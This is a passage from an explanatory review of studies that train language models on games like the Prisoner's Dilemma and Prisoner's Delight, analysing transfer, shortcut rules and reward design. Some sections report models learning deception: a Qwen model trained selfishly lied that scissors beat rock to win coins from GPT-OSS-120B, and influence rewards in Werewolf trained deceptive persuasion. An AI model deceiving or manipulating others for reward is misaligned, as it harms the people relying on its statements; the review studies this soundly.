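| Certain to cooperate in three quarters of the tables, certain to defect in the rest | 75% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gives cooperation 50% every time | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Certain to cooperate in half of the tables, certain to defect in the rest | 50% | 0.50 | −0.7 |
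| Certain to defect every time | 0% | 1.00 | −1.4 |

The second model cooperates much more often than it did before training, but its score is zero because squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. The third and fourth models cooperate equally often but score differently. Readers therefore can't tell from a transfer score how often a model defects, even in a game where defecting is always wrong.

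A model that starts from even odds can also gain far more than it can lose, since a perfect player would score 4.4 and the worst possible player −1.4. The average over many models can therefore be near zero even if most of them got worse.

### Two features that predict transfer

Caiata and colleagues wanted to predict transfer from the games alone, without looking at how models behaved. They described each game with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, equilibrium entropy, measures how evenly the equilibrium spreads its probability over the actions. For a game with n actions, where π(a) is the equilibrium probability of action a, it is:

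−Σ π(a) log π(a) / log n

In the Dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect with probability 1. The entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and cooperating, which has zero probability, adds nothing by convention. In the Delight, the equilibrium is to cooperate with probability 1, so the entropy is also 0.

The second number, best-response switching, measures how much a player's best action depends on what the other player does. The calculation finds the best reply to each of the other player's actions, then applies the same entropy formula to each action's share of those replies. In the Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to both actions, so its share is 1 and the score is 0. The score is also 0 in the Delight, where cooperating is the best reply to both.

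In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, the randomised equilibrium has an entropy of about 0.65 with Lorè and Heydari's payoffs. The best reply is to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so each action has a share of one half and the switching score is 1. Snowdrift has the same entropy and switching score with those payoffs, although a player there should do the opposite of what its partner does. These features measure how much good play varies, not which action it favours.

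To test the features, Caiata and colleagues removed one game from the data, fitted a formula to the transfer scores among the remaining games, and used it to predict transfer to and from the missing game. They compared these predictions with a baseline that used only the names of the training game and the test game. The two features reduced the squared prediction error by 0.360, with a 95% interval of 0.180 to 0.520. Predictions from the raw payoffs were no better than the baseline.

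Transfer depended mostly on the pair of games, which explained 77.1% of the variance in transfer scores. The model explained only 2.8%, and the remaining 20.1% came from models reacting differently to the same pair. All the models were small, so a much larger one might still behave differently.

Some of the transfer may have little to do with strategy. Training on Snowdrift, Pure Coordination or the Entry Game, in which two firms consider entering the same market, improved play in other games the most on average. In Pure Coordination, the players only need to choose the same action. The training target is 50% for each action whatever the payoffs are, so a model can learn to match it without reading them.

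Such a model could still earn a positive score in the Dilemma. Suppose it always chose the first action in the prompt before training. Because the order of the actions is random, it would be right in half of the tables and have an error of 0.50. If training on Pure Coordination taught it to give each action 50%, its error would fall to 0.25 and its score would be 0.7. It would improve only because it became less confident. This could help explain why the three best training games all have randomised targets, while the three weakest, including the Delight, all have a single correct action.

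### The exception of the Delight

Two other games, which Caiata and colleagues call Deadlock (T > P > R > S) and Compromise (T > P > S > R), share the Dilemma's values of 0 and 0. Defecting is dominant in both, but neither is a dilemma, because both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Training on any one of these three games improved play in the other two, at some of the highest rates in the study.

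Caiata and colleagues report "no meaningful transfer" in either direction between the Delight and the other three games, even though these two features put it in the same group. They also place the Delight among the weakest games to train on, along with the Trust Game, in which one player must rely on another to return a favour, and Bertrand Duopoly, in which two firms compete on price.

They attribute the exception to the dominant action, which is cooperative in the Delight and self-interested in the other three games. They argue that a model that has learned to commit to the cooperative action will do almost exactly the opposite of one that has learned to commit to the self-interested action.

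This explanation describes a real difference between the games, but it does not explain what the models learned. The prompts labeled the actions with random letters, so a model had to find the correct one from the payoffs. In the Delight, the cooperative action is also the self-interested one, so a model that had learned in the Dilemma to choose the dominant action, or to pursue its own points, should have succeeded in the Delight as well.

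If training on the Dilemma produced the opposite of good play in the Delight, the scores there should be clearly negative. A model that began at even odds and then always defected would score −1.4. Given how the score is defined, the absence of meaningful transfer suggests values near zero, which would mean the average error barely changed.

Several patterns could produce such an average. If one model learned to give the dominant action 90% and two others always chose the wrong one, their average score would be about 0.07. Or each model could confidently choose the right action in about three quarters of the tables. The finding is therefore weak evidence that learning to defect in the Dilemma causes defection in the Delight. It is better evidence that most of these small models did not learn a general rule for finding dominant actions, because such a rule would have produced large positive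 scores.

### Shortcut rules

A model may learn a rule that works in its training game but fails elsewhere. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a simpler rule that agrees with the intended one on all the training data. A learner that favours simple rules may learn the shortcut, because nothing in the training data rules it out.

Several rules give the correct answer every time in the Dilemma. They differ in what they would do in the Delight:

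| Rule for choosing an action | Dilemma | Deadlock | Compromise | Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the action that pays more whatever the other player does | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Choose the action that could earn the highest payoff | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Avoid the action that could earn the lowest payoff | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Choose the action that pays more when the players choose differently | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

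The last rule compares only T and S. T is larger in all four games, so the rule always selects defection. A model that learned this rule from the Dilemma would do well in Deadlock and Compromise but lose points in every round of the Delight. A model trained on the Delight could instead learn to choose the action that earns fewer points when the players choose differently. That choice is correct in every Delight table, but the model would then fail in the other three games.

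This rule is only an illustration, since Caiata and colleagues did not test which comparisons their models made. But a narrow rule like this could separate the Delight from the other three games without any model having learned to value cooperation or selfishness.

A model that compares T with S would defect in the Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and the Delight, as a rival would, but without taking the other player's score into account. Defecting in all four games, including the Delight, would therefore not be enough to show that a model had become a rival.

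The second rule in the table makes the lack of transfer more surprising. A dominant action beats the alternative in every column, so it must also offer the chance of the highest payoff. A model could therefore succeed in all four games without understanding dominance, by choosing the action with the highest possible payoff. If the models had reliably learned even this simple rule from the Dilemma, they would have played the Delight well.

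Choices alone cannot show which rule a model uses. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), which studies fine-tuned agents in a different task, found errors that fit a shortcut but cautioned that behaviour cannot identify the mechanism. Researchers could narrow down the possible rules by changing one payoff at a time. If a model's choices in the Delight changed with the gap between T and S but not with R or P, that would be much stronger evidence for the narrow rule than its defection rate.

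Some training examples would also make this shortcut harder to learn. Huh and Mohapatra included questions that gave the other player's choice and asked for the best reply. A model that compares T with S would always answer "defect", which is wrong in Snowdrift when the other player defects. To answer correctly, the model has to compare the payoffs of its own two actions, given the other player's choice.

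### Training on more varied games

A fixed ranking of payoffs makes shortcuts easy to find. In the Dilemma, for example, T is always larger than S. Random payoffs remove such regularities. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights on newly generated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The training games had two or three actions per player, and a solver supplied the equilibrium answers.

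The model improved on larger games that it had not seen. With five actions per player, it found a nearly optimal pair of strategies within four attempts in 61% of games, compared with 2% before training. The trained model succeeded on its first attempt in 33% of games.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the trained model could ignore bad actions. They expanded games from three actions per player to twelve, adding only actions that no sensible player would choose once the other player's bad actions were also ruled out. The trained model solved 95% of these games, but 6% when the added actions had random payoffs that changed the equilibrium. The untrained model failed at both kinds of game, so training had taught the model something about which actions to disregard.

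The model may still not fully understand dominance. The added rows contained payoffs lower than any in the original game, so the model could have discarded those rows just because the numbers were extreme. But reordering the rows and columns hardly affected its performance, so it probably wasn't using a rule based on position.

The contrast with Caiata and colleagues suggests that varied examples help a model learn more general rules. It doesn't prove this, because Nie and colleagues also used a larger model and only zero-sum games. It would be fairer to train one of the small models on the Dilemma and Snowdrift together and then test it on the Delight. The T-versus-S rule would fail in many of the Snowdrift examples, so the model would need to learn something else to get them right.

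*GIFT* (2026) comes closer to this by training on several matrix games, including the Dilemma, Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt. It randomly reverses the sign of all the payoffs and shifts them up or down by 100. The paper describes these changes as preserving each game's strategic structure, but the sign reversal does so only partly. It turns the Dilemma into another Dilemma with the two actions swapped, but turns Snowdrift into a Stag Hunt. These changes still make training more varied, as long as the scoring uses the new payoffs.

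### Applying the results to the imitation study

Caiata and colleagues' models had less than half as many weights as Lore and colleagues' student model. They were also trained on single letters without explanations, and their prompts contained no friends, team-mates or heads of state. Caiata and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether a rule learned in one social setting carries over to another.

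The two studies also labelled the actions differently. Lore and colleagues always used "C" and "D", so their student could learn to answer C about three times in four without looking at the payoffs. The newer study used random letters, which made that impossible. The lack of transfer it found between the Dilemma and the Delight is therefore not evidence against the idea that Lore and colleagues' student settled on one overall rate of answering C.

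The payoffs also differed slightly. Caiata and colleagues required that the two players in the Dilemma earn more in total when both cooperate than when one exploits the other (2R > T + S). Lorè and Heydari's Dilemma, which Lore and colleagues also used, does not meet this condition.

Finally, both studies trained models to reproduce supplied answers. Models trained with rewards for their own choices could generalize differently to other games, so *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) tests reward-trained models on games outside their training.

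## Training by reward, selfish and moral

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own play rather than giving it answers to copy. A model rewarded for its own points should therefore move towards defection in the Dilemma and towards cooperation in the Delight. Researchers have tested the prediction for the Dilemma on language models, and have also tried rewards that encode a moral rule.

### How points change a model's choices

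A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the software scores each attempt, then subtracts the group's average from each score. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this difference the attempt's advantage. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

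Suppose a model plays four one-shot Dilemmas in which T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and its partner cooperates every time. The model cooperates in three games and defects in one, so it scores 3, 3, 3 and 5, an average of 3.5. Each cooperative choice has an advantage of −0.5 and the defection +1.5, so the model becomes more likely to defect. If the partner had defected every time, the scores would have been 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the defection would still have scored highest. With Lorè and Heydari's Delight payoffs and a cooperative partner, the same four choices score 10, 10, 10 and 5. The defection then has an advantage of −3.75, and training makes defection less likely.

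GRPO subtracts the average reward of the model's own attempts, not the opponent's score, so it does not in itself reward outscoring the opponent. Subtracting this average does not change the expected direction of training when each attempt's reward depends only on that attempt. Gao and colleagues prove that a contest between attempts arises when the reward depends on the other attempts, as with a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. In separate games of the Dilemma, the reward for one attempt does not depend on the others.

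Over many one-shot games, the average change in a model's log-odds of cooperating is proportional to

p(1 − p) × gain from cooperating

where p is its current probability of cooperating. The first part is small when the model nearly always makes the same choice, because a group of attempts then rarely contains both actions to compare. The second part is the difference in expected points, and its sign sets the direction.

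With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from cooperating rather than defecting is −1 − q, where q is the partner's chance of cooperating. In self-play the partner is a copy of the same model, so q equals the model's own chance of cooperating, p, but the update treats q as fixed. The gain is −1.9 when both players cooperate 90% of the time, −1.5 at 50% and −1.1 at 10%. Because it is always negative, each update makes both players cooperate less, until they almost always defect and earn about 1 point each instead of 3.

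The update leaves out how each choice affects the partner's payoff. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating gives the partner 3 extra points if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects, or 4 − p on average. Subtracting the player's own loss leaves a net gain of 3 − 2p for the pair, which is positive for every p. Two learners that each maximised the pair's total would therefore move towards full cooperation from the same starting point.

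In the Delight, the selfish update already favours cooperation, since the gain from cooperating is 1 + 4q with Lorè and Heydari's payoffs. Lorè and colleagues' student would lose about four points each time it defected against a partner like itself, a large and consistent signal. Reward training on the Delight should therefore remove the defection that remained after imitation training, provided that the student still tries both actions. This prediction is calculated from the payoffs, and the two main studies of reward training on the Dilemma did not test it because they did not include a game like the Delight.

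### Drift towards greedy play

Small neural networks trained this way on the repeated Dilemma usually learn to defect every time. Language models might have kept cooperating, because they start with habits of cooperation learned from human text and later training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using models of 4 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model against itself, using LoRA and a version of GRPO in which each player learned from its own points.

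Each game lasted ten rounds. The training credited each move with the points from that round plus discounted points from later rounds, so a defection that provoked retaliation would lose some of its credit. In the repeated Dilemma, the prompt did not name the game and called the actions A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. They submit requests at the same time, and if they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. The pair earns most when each item goes to whoever values it more.

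Trust-and-Split uses only coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before requesting coins. If the winner asks for all ten coins and the loser asks for none, they earn 100 and 0 points, and over many rounds they take turns benefiting. If both ask for all ten, the loser earns 5 points, but its partner earns 50 fewer.

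Every model that Piche and colleagues trained learned to play greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the items game, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In the coins game, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Two models trained this way earned 27.5 points each per round, although full cooperation would have earned them 50.

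Taking more was the better reply in each round, so self-interest could explain these models' choices without their misreading the games or aiming to make their partners lose. But they may have learned a narrower rule. The Dilemma always labeled cooperation A and defection B, so a model could have learned to answer B whatever the payoffs. That model would also defect in a Delight with the same labels. Piche and colleagues did not test for this.

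Selfish training also taught a model to lie when lying increased its reward. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the coins game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. They kept the larger model's weights fixed and set it to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single training run against GPT-5 nano produced similar exploitation.

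### Advantage Alignment

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that when one agent's strategy changes, the best strategy for the others changes too, which is a problem for a learner that treats its opponent as fixed. It describes an early remedy, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent models how its actions will affect its opponent's next update. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. But the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, so it is impractical for language models.

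Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It assumes that an opponent favours actions that bring the opponent higher returns. A player can therefore encourage helpful behaviour by being generous after rounds that went well for it, and discourage harmful behaviour by being less generous after rounds that went badly. The credit for player 1's move in round t is

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

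A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two players' advantages in round t, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ gives less weight to rounds that are further apart. When β is 0, the formula gives ordinary selfish training.

The formula rewards cooperation if earlier rounds went well for the player, and defection if they went badly. In the Dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose a cooperative move by player 1 has an advantage of −1 for itself and +3 for its partner. If the only earlier round had an advantage of +2 for player 1, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2, or 2.43. The total credit is +1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2 instead, the total is −3.43 and training makes cooperation less likely.

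Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with eight random seeds. Half the time, the model played against an earlier version of itself instead of the current one, which stopped it from adapting to only one style of play. They then tested it against different partners, including cooperators and defectors. In the items game, the cooperators and defectors followed fixed rules. In the coins game, they were models trained with different rewards. Cooperators were rewarded for the pair's total points, and defectors for their own.

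| Pairing (average points per round) | Items game | Coins game |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against a cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment against a defector | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Cooperator against a defector | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment models cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to defectors, while unconditional cooperators lost heavily. The models also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, so the training did not simply make them kind. In the Dilemma, though, they cooperated with cooperators and with each other, earning close to 3 points a round, and lost only the first round against defectors.

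Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment models and trained new, selfish learners against them. These learners learned to cooperate, because defecting against a partner that retaliates earns fewer points overall. Rewarding a model for its own points can therefore lead to either cooperation or defection in the same repeated game, depending on its training partner.

The method is not fully reliable. In each of the two negotiation games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the coins game with another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. Training also requires access to both players' rewards. Asking an untrained model to play tit-for-tat was simpler and roughly worked in the Dilemma, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the two negotiation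 games.

Reciprocity makes it harder to infer a model's motives from its choices in the Delight. If the partner has played badly in earlier rounds, the extra term in the formula can outweigh the model's own losses and favour defection. A model trained this way might therefore defect in a repeated Delight to punish its partner, even if it is not a rival and has read the payoffs correctly. A one-shot game has no earlier rounds to punish, which rules out this explanation unless the model carries over the habit of punishing from training.

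### Moral rewards in the Dilemma

Piche and colleagues changed how a selfish learner's moves earned credit, while Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi changed the reward itself in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, using proximal policy optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation compares each score with a learned estimate of the expected score instead of a group average.

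The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each prompt showed the payoff table and both players' previous moves, with cooperation labelled "action1" and defection "action2". The main opponent played tit-for-tat. In other runs the opponent was a second learning model, a random player, or one that always cooperated or always defected.

The table below defines the four main rewards. Its last two columns, calculated from the formulas, show how much more reward a player gets in a round by cooperating than by defecting.

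| Reward | Formula | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Own points | −1 | −1 |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own points plus the partner's points | +2 | +2 |
| Game and deontological | Own points, minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | +2 | −1 |

Every version also gave −6 for any answer other than the two labels. Deontological ethics judges actions by rules, and the rule here was not to defect against someone who had just cooperated. Utilitarian ethics judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, which the reward measured as total points.

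The utilitarian reward nearly turns the Dilemma into the Delight. It gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when the players choose differently and 2 for mutual defection, so cooperating is dominant. But the prompt still contained the Dilemma's payoffs and an instruction to get the highest possible score in points. The model had to learn to cooperate despite both, and it got no practice reading a Delight table because the prompt never showed one.

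This utilitarian reward does not favour full cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma either. With Lorè and Heydari's payoffs, a defector and a cooperator together earn more than two cooperators do. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating raises the expected reward by 6 − 8q, which is positive only when q is below three quarters. Two copies of a model trained on that version should therefore settle near 75% cooperation.

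After 1,000 rounds of updates, the models mostly chose the moves their rewards favored. The model with the game reward defected nearly 100% of the time. The model with the deontological reward almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated. During training it also came to prefer cooperation in general, even though its reward favored neither move after the partner defected. The model with the utilitarian reward reached mutual cooperation with a partner playing tit-for-tat. The model with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often across five runs, but avoided defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Training against another learning model gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

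The selfish model's defection was a poor way to earn points against tit-for-tat. Always defecting earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while always cooperating earns 3 every round. Tennant and colleagues call defection a classic equilibrium against this opponent, but that is true only for a player who values the next round's points at less than a third of this round's. Their reward for each move counts only that round's points, so training ignored the points later lost to retaliation, and the model learned to play each round as if it were the only one.

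It is also hard to say how much any of these rewards changed cooperation, because the untrained model could not give a legal answer to the prompt with the payoff table and so has no cooperation rate for comparison. Training taught it the answer format and what to choose at the same time. In about one in six early runs, the model never learned to give a legal answer, and Tennant and colleagues excluded those runs.

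### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues also tried to reverse the selfish training. They trained a model on the game reward for 500 updates and then on a deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They use "unlearning" to mean giving a principle a different priority, not erasing knowledge.

Cooperation rose in the second half of training, but not to the level reached after 1,000 updates with a purely moral reward. This may be because the moral phase was half as long. In later tests against a random player, however, the retrained models behaved much like models trained only with a moral reward.

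The two models still differed on a prompt that mentioned a game and the other player's last move but gave no payoffs. The model with selfish and then deontological training was more likely than chance to defect after the other player defected. The model with only deontological training was more likely than chance to cooperate after the other player cooperated. The selfish training may have had some lasting effect, though neither response violates the deontological rule.

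### Other games and reworded prompts

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four new games against a random partner. Two were the Stag Hunt and Chicken (also called Snowdrift). In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to choose the same action but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, they also want to match, but they earn 4 points each if both defect and only 1 each if both cooperate. None of the four games is like the Delight or has a dominant action.

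Each model played much the same way in all five games, including the Dilemma. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in Defective Coordination. Against a random partner in that game, cooperating produces an average total of 1 point and defecting produces 4, so the model was failing at the goal its reward encoded. It had learned to cooperate, which always served that goal in the Dilemma, rather than to choose whichever move produced the largest total.

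The selfish model's play is harder to interpret. A recalculation shows what each action earns, on average, against a partner that chooses at random:

| Game | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Defective Coordination | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Prisoner's Delight (not tested) | 6.5 | 3.5 |

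A model that always defected would lose points only in Bach or Stravinsky, and only half a point a round. The tests therefore made it hard to tell whether a model was pursuing its own points or had simply learned to defect. Adding the Delight would have shown the difference, since a model that defects there against a random partner loses 3 points a round with Lorè and Heydari's payoffs.

Changes to the labels give clearer evidence. The models played the same way when "action3" and "action4" replaced the original labels. But when Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels and swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse. The models kept choosing the word that training had rewarded, although it now had the opposite meaning in the payoff table.

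The order of the table's rows and columns also affected the models' choices. Reversing only the rows or only the columns changed little, but reversing both made the selfish model cooperate as often as it had previously defected. It then appeared more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological models. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models had attached meaning to the order of the two labels.

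A selfish model of this kind would probably defect in a Delight that listed its actions in the familiar order, and might cooperate if the order were reversed. Its defection would then come from a shortcut rather than from the payoffs. Caiata and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by randomising the labels and ordering in their prompts. Tennant and colleagues randomised the order in which the instructions mentioned the labels, but in the main training runs action1 always meant cooperate and came first in the payoff table.

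Rewording the prompt had a smaller effect as long as it still gave the payoffs. When Tennant and colleagues described the payoffs in sentences and called the other player a friend, the models chose much as before. Their choices moved closer to random when the prompt gave no numbers, as in a story about two flatmates who must each decide whether to clean. Even then, the selfish model leaned towards defection and the moral models towards cooperation.

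The habits also appeared when the prompt mentioned only "a game" and two action labels, with no further details to analyse. Most models chose one label more than 80% of the time, and the deontological model usually chose the one that had stood for cooperation in other tests. Tennant and colleagues say moral or selfish values may have spread to new situations, but they acknowledge that a model might just be choosing the label with the lower number. The label and table results make the second explanation more plausible, at least for this small model.

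### Rewards for winning and for specific skills

The results on the Dilemma depend heavily on what the reward measures, and research on more complex social games suggests the same. In *Werewolf* and *Avalon*, players have secret roles, argue in public and vote, and one side tries to identify hidden enemies. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared a reward for winning with rewards for particular skills.

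When a model received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its progress was erratic. In *Werewolf*, its average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38, while in *Avalon* it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A win depends on many statements and votes, including other players' mistakes, so it is hard to tell from the result which of the model's choices helped. The one-shot Dilemma avoids this problem because the score follows directly from a single pair of choices.

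More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for working out other players' hidden roles, one Qwen model's accuracy in *Avalon* rose from about 55% to 78%. The simple reward for winning also worked when a model always played the assassin, who can win at the end by identifying one particular opponent. In that role, the result depends heavily on a single decision.

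In another test, a model played an ally of the hidden werewolf. Its reward depended on whether other players voted for its chosen target and spared the werewolf. All five models improved, by a reported 2.1% to 28.7%. A reward for influence can therefore train deception as readily as teamwork. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion alone may make a model more influential without making its beliefs more accurate.

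They then trained models to control every player on one side, rewarding them for working out players' roles and influencing votes but not for winning. In six-player *Werewolf*, the trained side's win rate still rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The study does not measure cooperation and defection, so it cannot show whether such training makes a model more selfish in a matrix game. It does support the view that the effect of reinforcement learning on social behaviour depends on the reward and the setting.

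Cooperation can also rise while attention to payoffs falls. *Coopshift* (2026) tests a model at seven stages of training on five games, including a public goods game and a form of the Dilemma. Average cooperation in one-shot games rose by 11.22 percentage points between a stage trained on human feedback, labelled RLHF, and a later one labelled IFRL.

With a long history of earlier rounds, cooperation rose by 14.53 points but almost stopped responding to the payoffs. Its fitted fall across the range of payoffs tested shrank from 12.63 percentage points to 0.75. The Delight was not one of the five games. A model that often cooperates regardless of the payoffs would score well in that game, and one that had learned to defect regardless of them would score badly, but neither score would show that the model had understood the game.

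## Training on economic and step-by-step reasoning

Tennant and colleagues' models learned which label to choose without reliably learning to read the payoffs. A developer could instead show a model how to calculate the better action. A model that cooperates in the Dilemma out of habit might defect after doing this calculation, but the same calculation should lead it to cooperate in the Delight.

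Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on worked calculations for two kinds of player. *Homo economicus* cares only about its own expected payoff. *Homo moralis* also considers what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy, an idea that economists borrowed from Immanuel Kant's ethics. It gives this second amount a weight of k, between 0 and 1, and values an action at

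(1 − k) × expected payoff + k × payoff if both acted alike

The formula does not include the other player's points, so *homo moralis* is not an altruist. When k is 0, *homo moralis* is the same as *homo economicus*.

With the Dilemma payoffs used by Lorè and Heydari, cooperating changes a player's expected payoff by −1 − 4q, where q is the chance that the other player cooperates. If both players act alike, cooperating raises the payoff by R − P, or 2 points. Giving the first change a weight of 1 − k and the second a weight of k makes the overall gain from cooperating (1 − k)(−1 − 4q) + 2k, which is positive when k is greater than (1 + 4q)/(3 + 4q). That threshold is 1/3 if the other player is certain to defect and 5/7 if they are certain to cooperate. Lu and colleagues trained their moral model with k at 0.5. A player with that k, choosing between the two actions in this Dilemma, should cooperate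 only if it thinks q is below 1/4, because defecting gains more when the other player is likely to cooperate.

In the Delight, the gain from cooperating is (1 − k)(1 + 4q) + 8k. Both preferences favour cooperation, so the gain is positive for every k from 0 to 1. When k is 0.5, it lies between 4.5 and 6.5 points. A model that defected in the Delight after this training would therefore be making a mistake.

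### Play before and after training

Lu and colleagues used a sequential version of the Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The model had to state in advance what it would do as the first player and how it would reply to cooperation and to defection. The researchers ran each of six payoff tables 50 times and limited replies to 20 characters, so the model could not write out a calculation. The table shows average cooperation rates, including those of 112 human volunteers from an earlier experiment.

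| Player | Moving first | Replying to cooperation | Replying to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o trained as *homo economicus* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained as *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Before training, GPT-4o cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the payoffs were, while the volunteers cooperated more when cooperating paid better. Telling GPT-4o in the prompt that it was self-interested did not change this, and it still cooperated at a high rate. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had cooperation rates close to zero on the same tasks without any fine-tuning, except that they accepted offers in a bargaining game.

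For each preference, Lu and colleagues generated 400 training examples with different payoffs, all satisfying T > R > P > S. The calculations used the rates at which the volunteers had expected other people to cooperate: 33% when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection. Each answer showed the calculation and ended with three digits, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect.

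In one example for *homo economicus*, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 90, 81, 38 and 34. The second player should defect whether the first player cooperates or defects, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The first player expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or 47.16, from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38, or 43.72, from defecting. The answer is 1|0|0, which means cooperating when moving first and defecting in both cases when moving second. A selfish player can gain by cooperating first because the other player may reciprocate.

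After training, the self-interested model gave this same answer, 1|0|0, for all six test tables. Defecting as the second player is always right for *homo economicus*. But a recalculation with the beliefs used in training shows that cooperating first gives a higher payoff in only one of the six tables. Cooperating first was also a mistake under the more optimistic beliefs the model reported, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was best. The model may therefore have learned a common answer instead of how to calculate it.

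Its play in two games outside the training set supports this. In the Trust Game, a player who has received an investment can return some of the proceeds or keep them all. The self-interested model returned some in 55% of runs, down from 95% before training, even though keeping everything always earns more. In the Ultimatum Game, a player accepts or rejects an offered split, and rejecting it leaves both players with almost nothing. The least generous offer earned the player 15 points if accepted and 10 if rejected. GPT-4o accepted this offer 54% of the time before the self-interest training and never afterwards.

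The moral model responded to the payoffs somewhat better. It returned cooperation in only 32% of runs when T, R, P and S were 90, 45, 15 and 10. With those payoffs, two players who follow the same strategy earn more on average if one exploits the other (50 points) than if both cooperate (45), since each is equally likely to move first. A player who asks what would happen if everyone acted alike therefore has reason to defect. But with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, the model always returned cooperation, even though recalculating from the training beliefs also narrowly favours defection.

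These two versions of GPT-4o started from the same model and trained on the same number of worked calculations, but one stopped returning cooperation while the other mostly continued. The difference came from what the calculations were meant to maximise, so teaching a model to calculate does not by itself make it defect.

A second test shows that the moral training did not make the model generally more cooperative either. Lu and colleagues had copies of each model set prices for two competing firms, where cooperation would mean higher prices for customers. When the prompt encouraged a focus on long-term profit, the original GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, the self-interested model 1.73 and the moral model 1.64. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The moral model therefore colluded less than the self-interested model, although it had cooperated more in the Prisoner's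 Dilemma.

Lu and colleagues did not test their models on the Delight, where their training could lead to wrong answers. Because T was greater than R and P was greater than S in every training example, every self-interested answer ended in 0|0. In a sequential Delight, the correct answer is 1|1|1. A model would find this answer if it had learned to compare the payoffs, but it would defect whenever it moved second if it had learned to end its answers with two zeros.

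### Reasoning models in one-shot games

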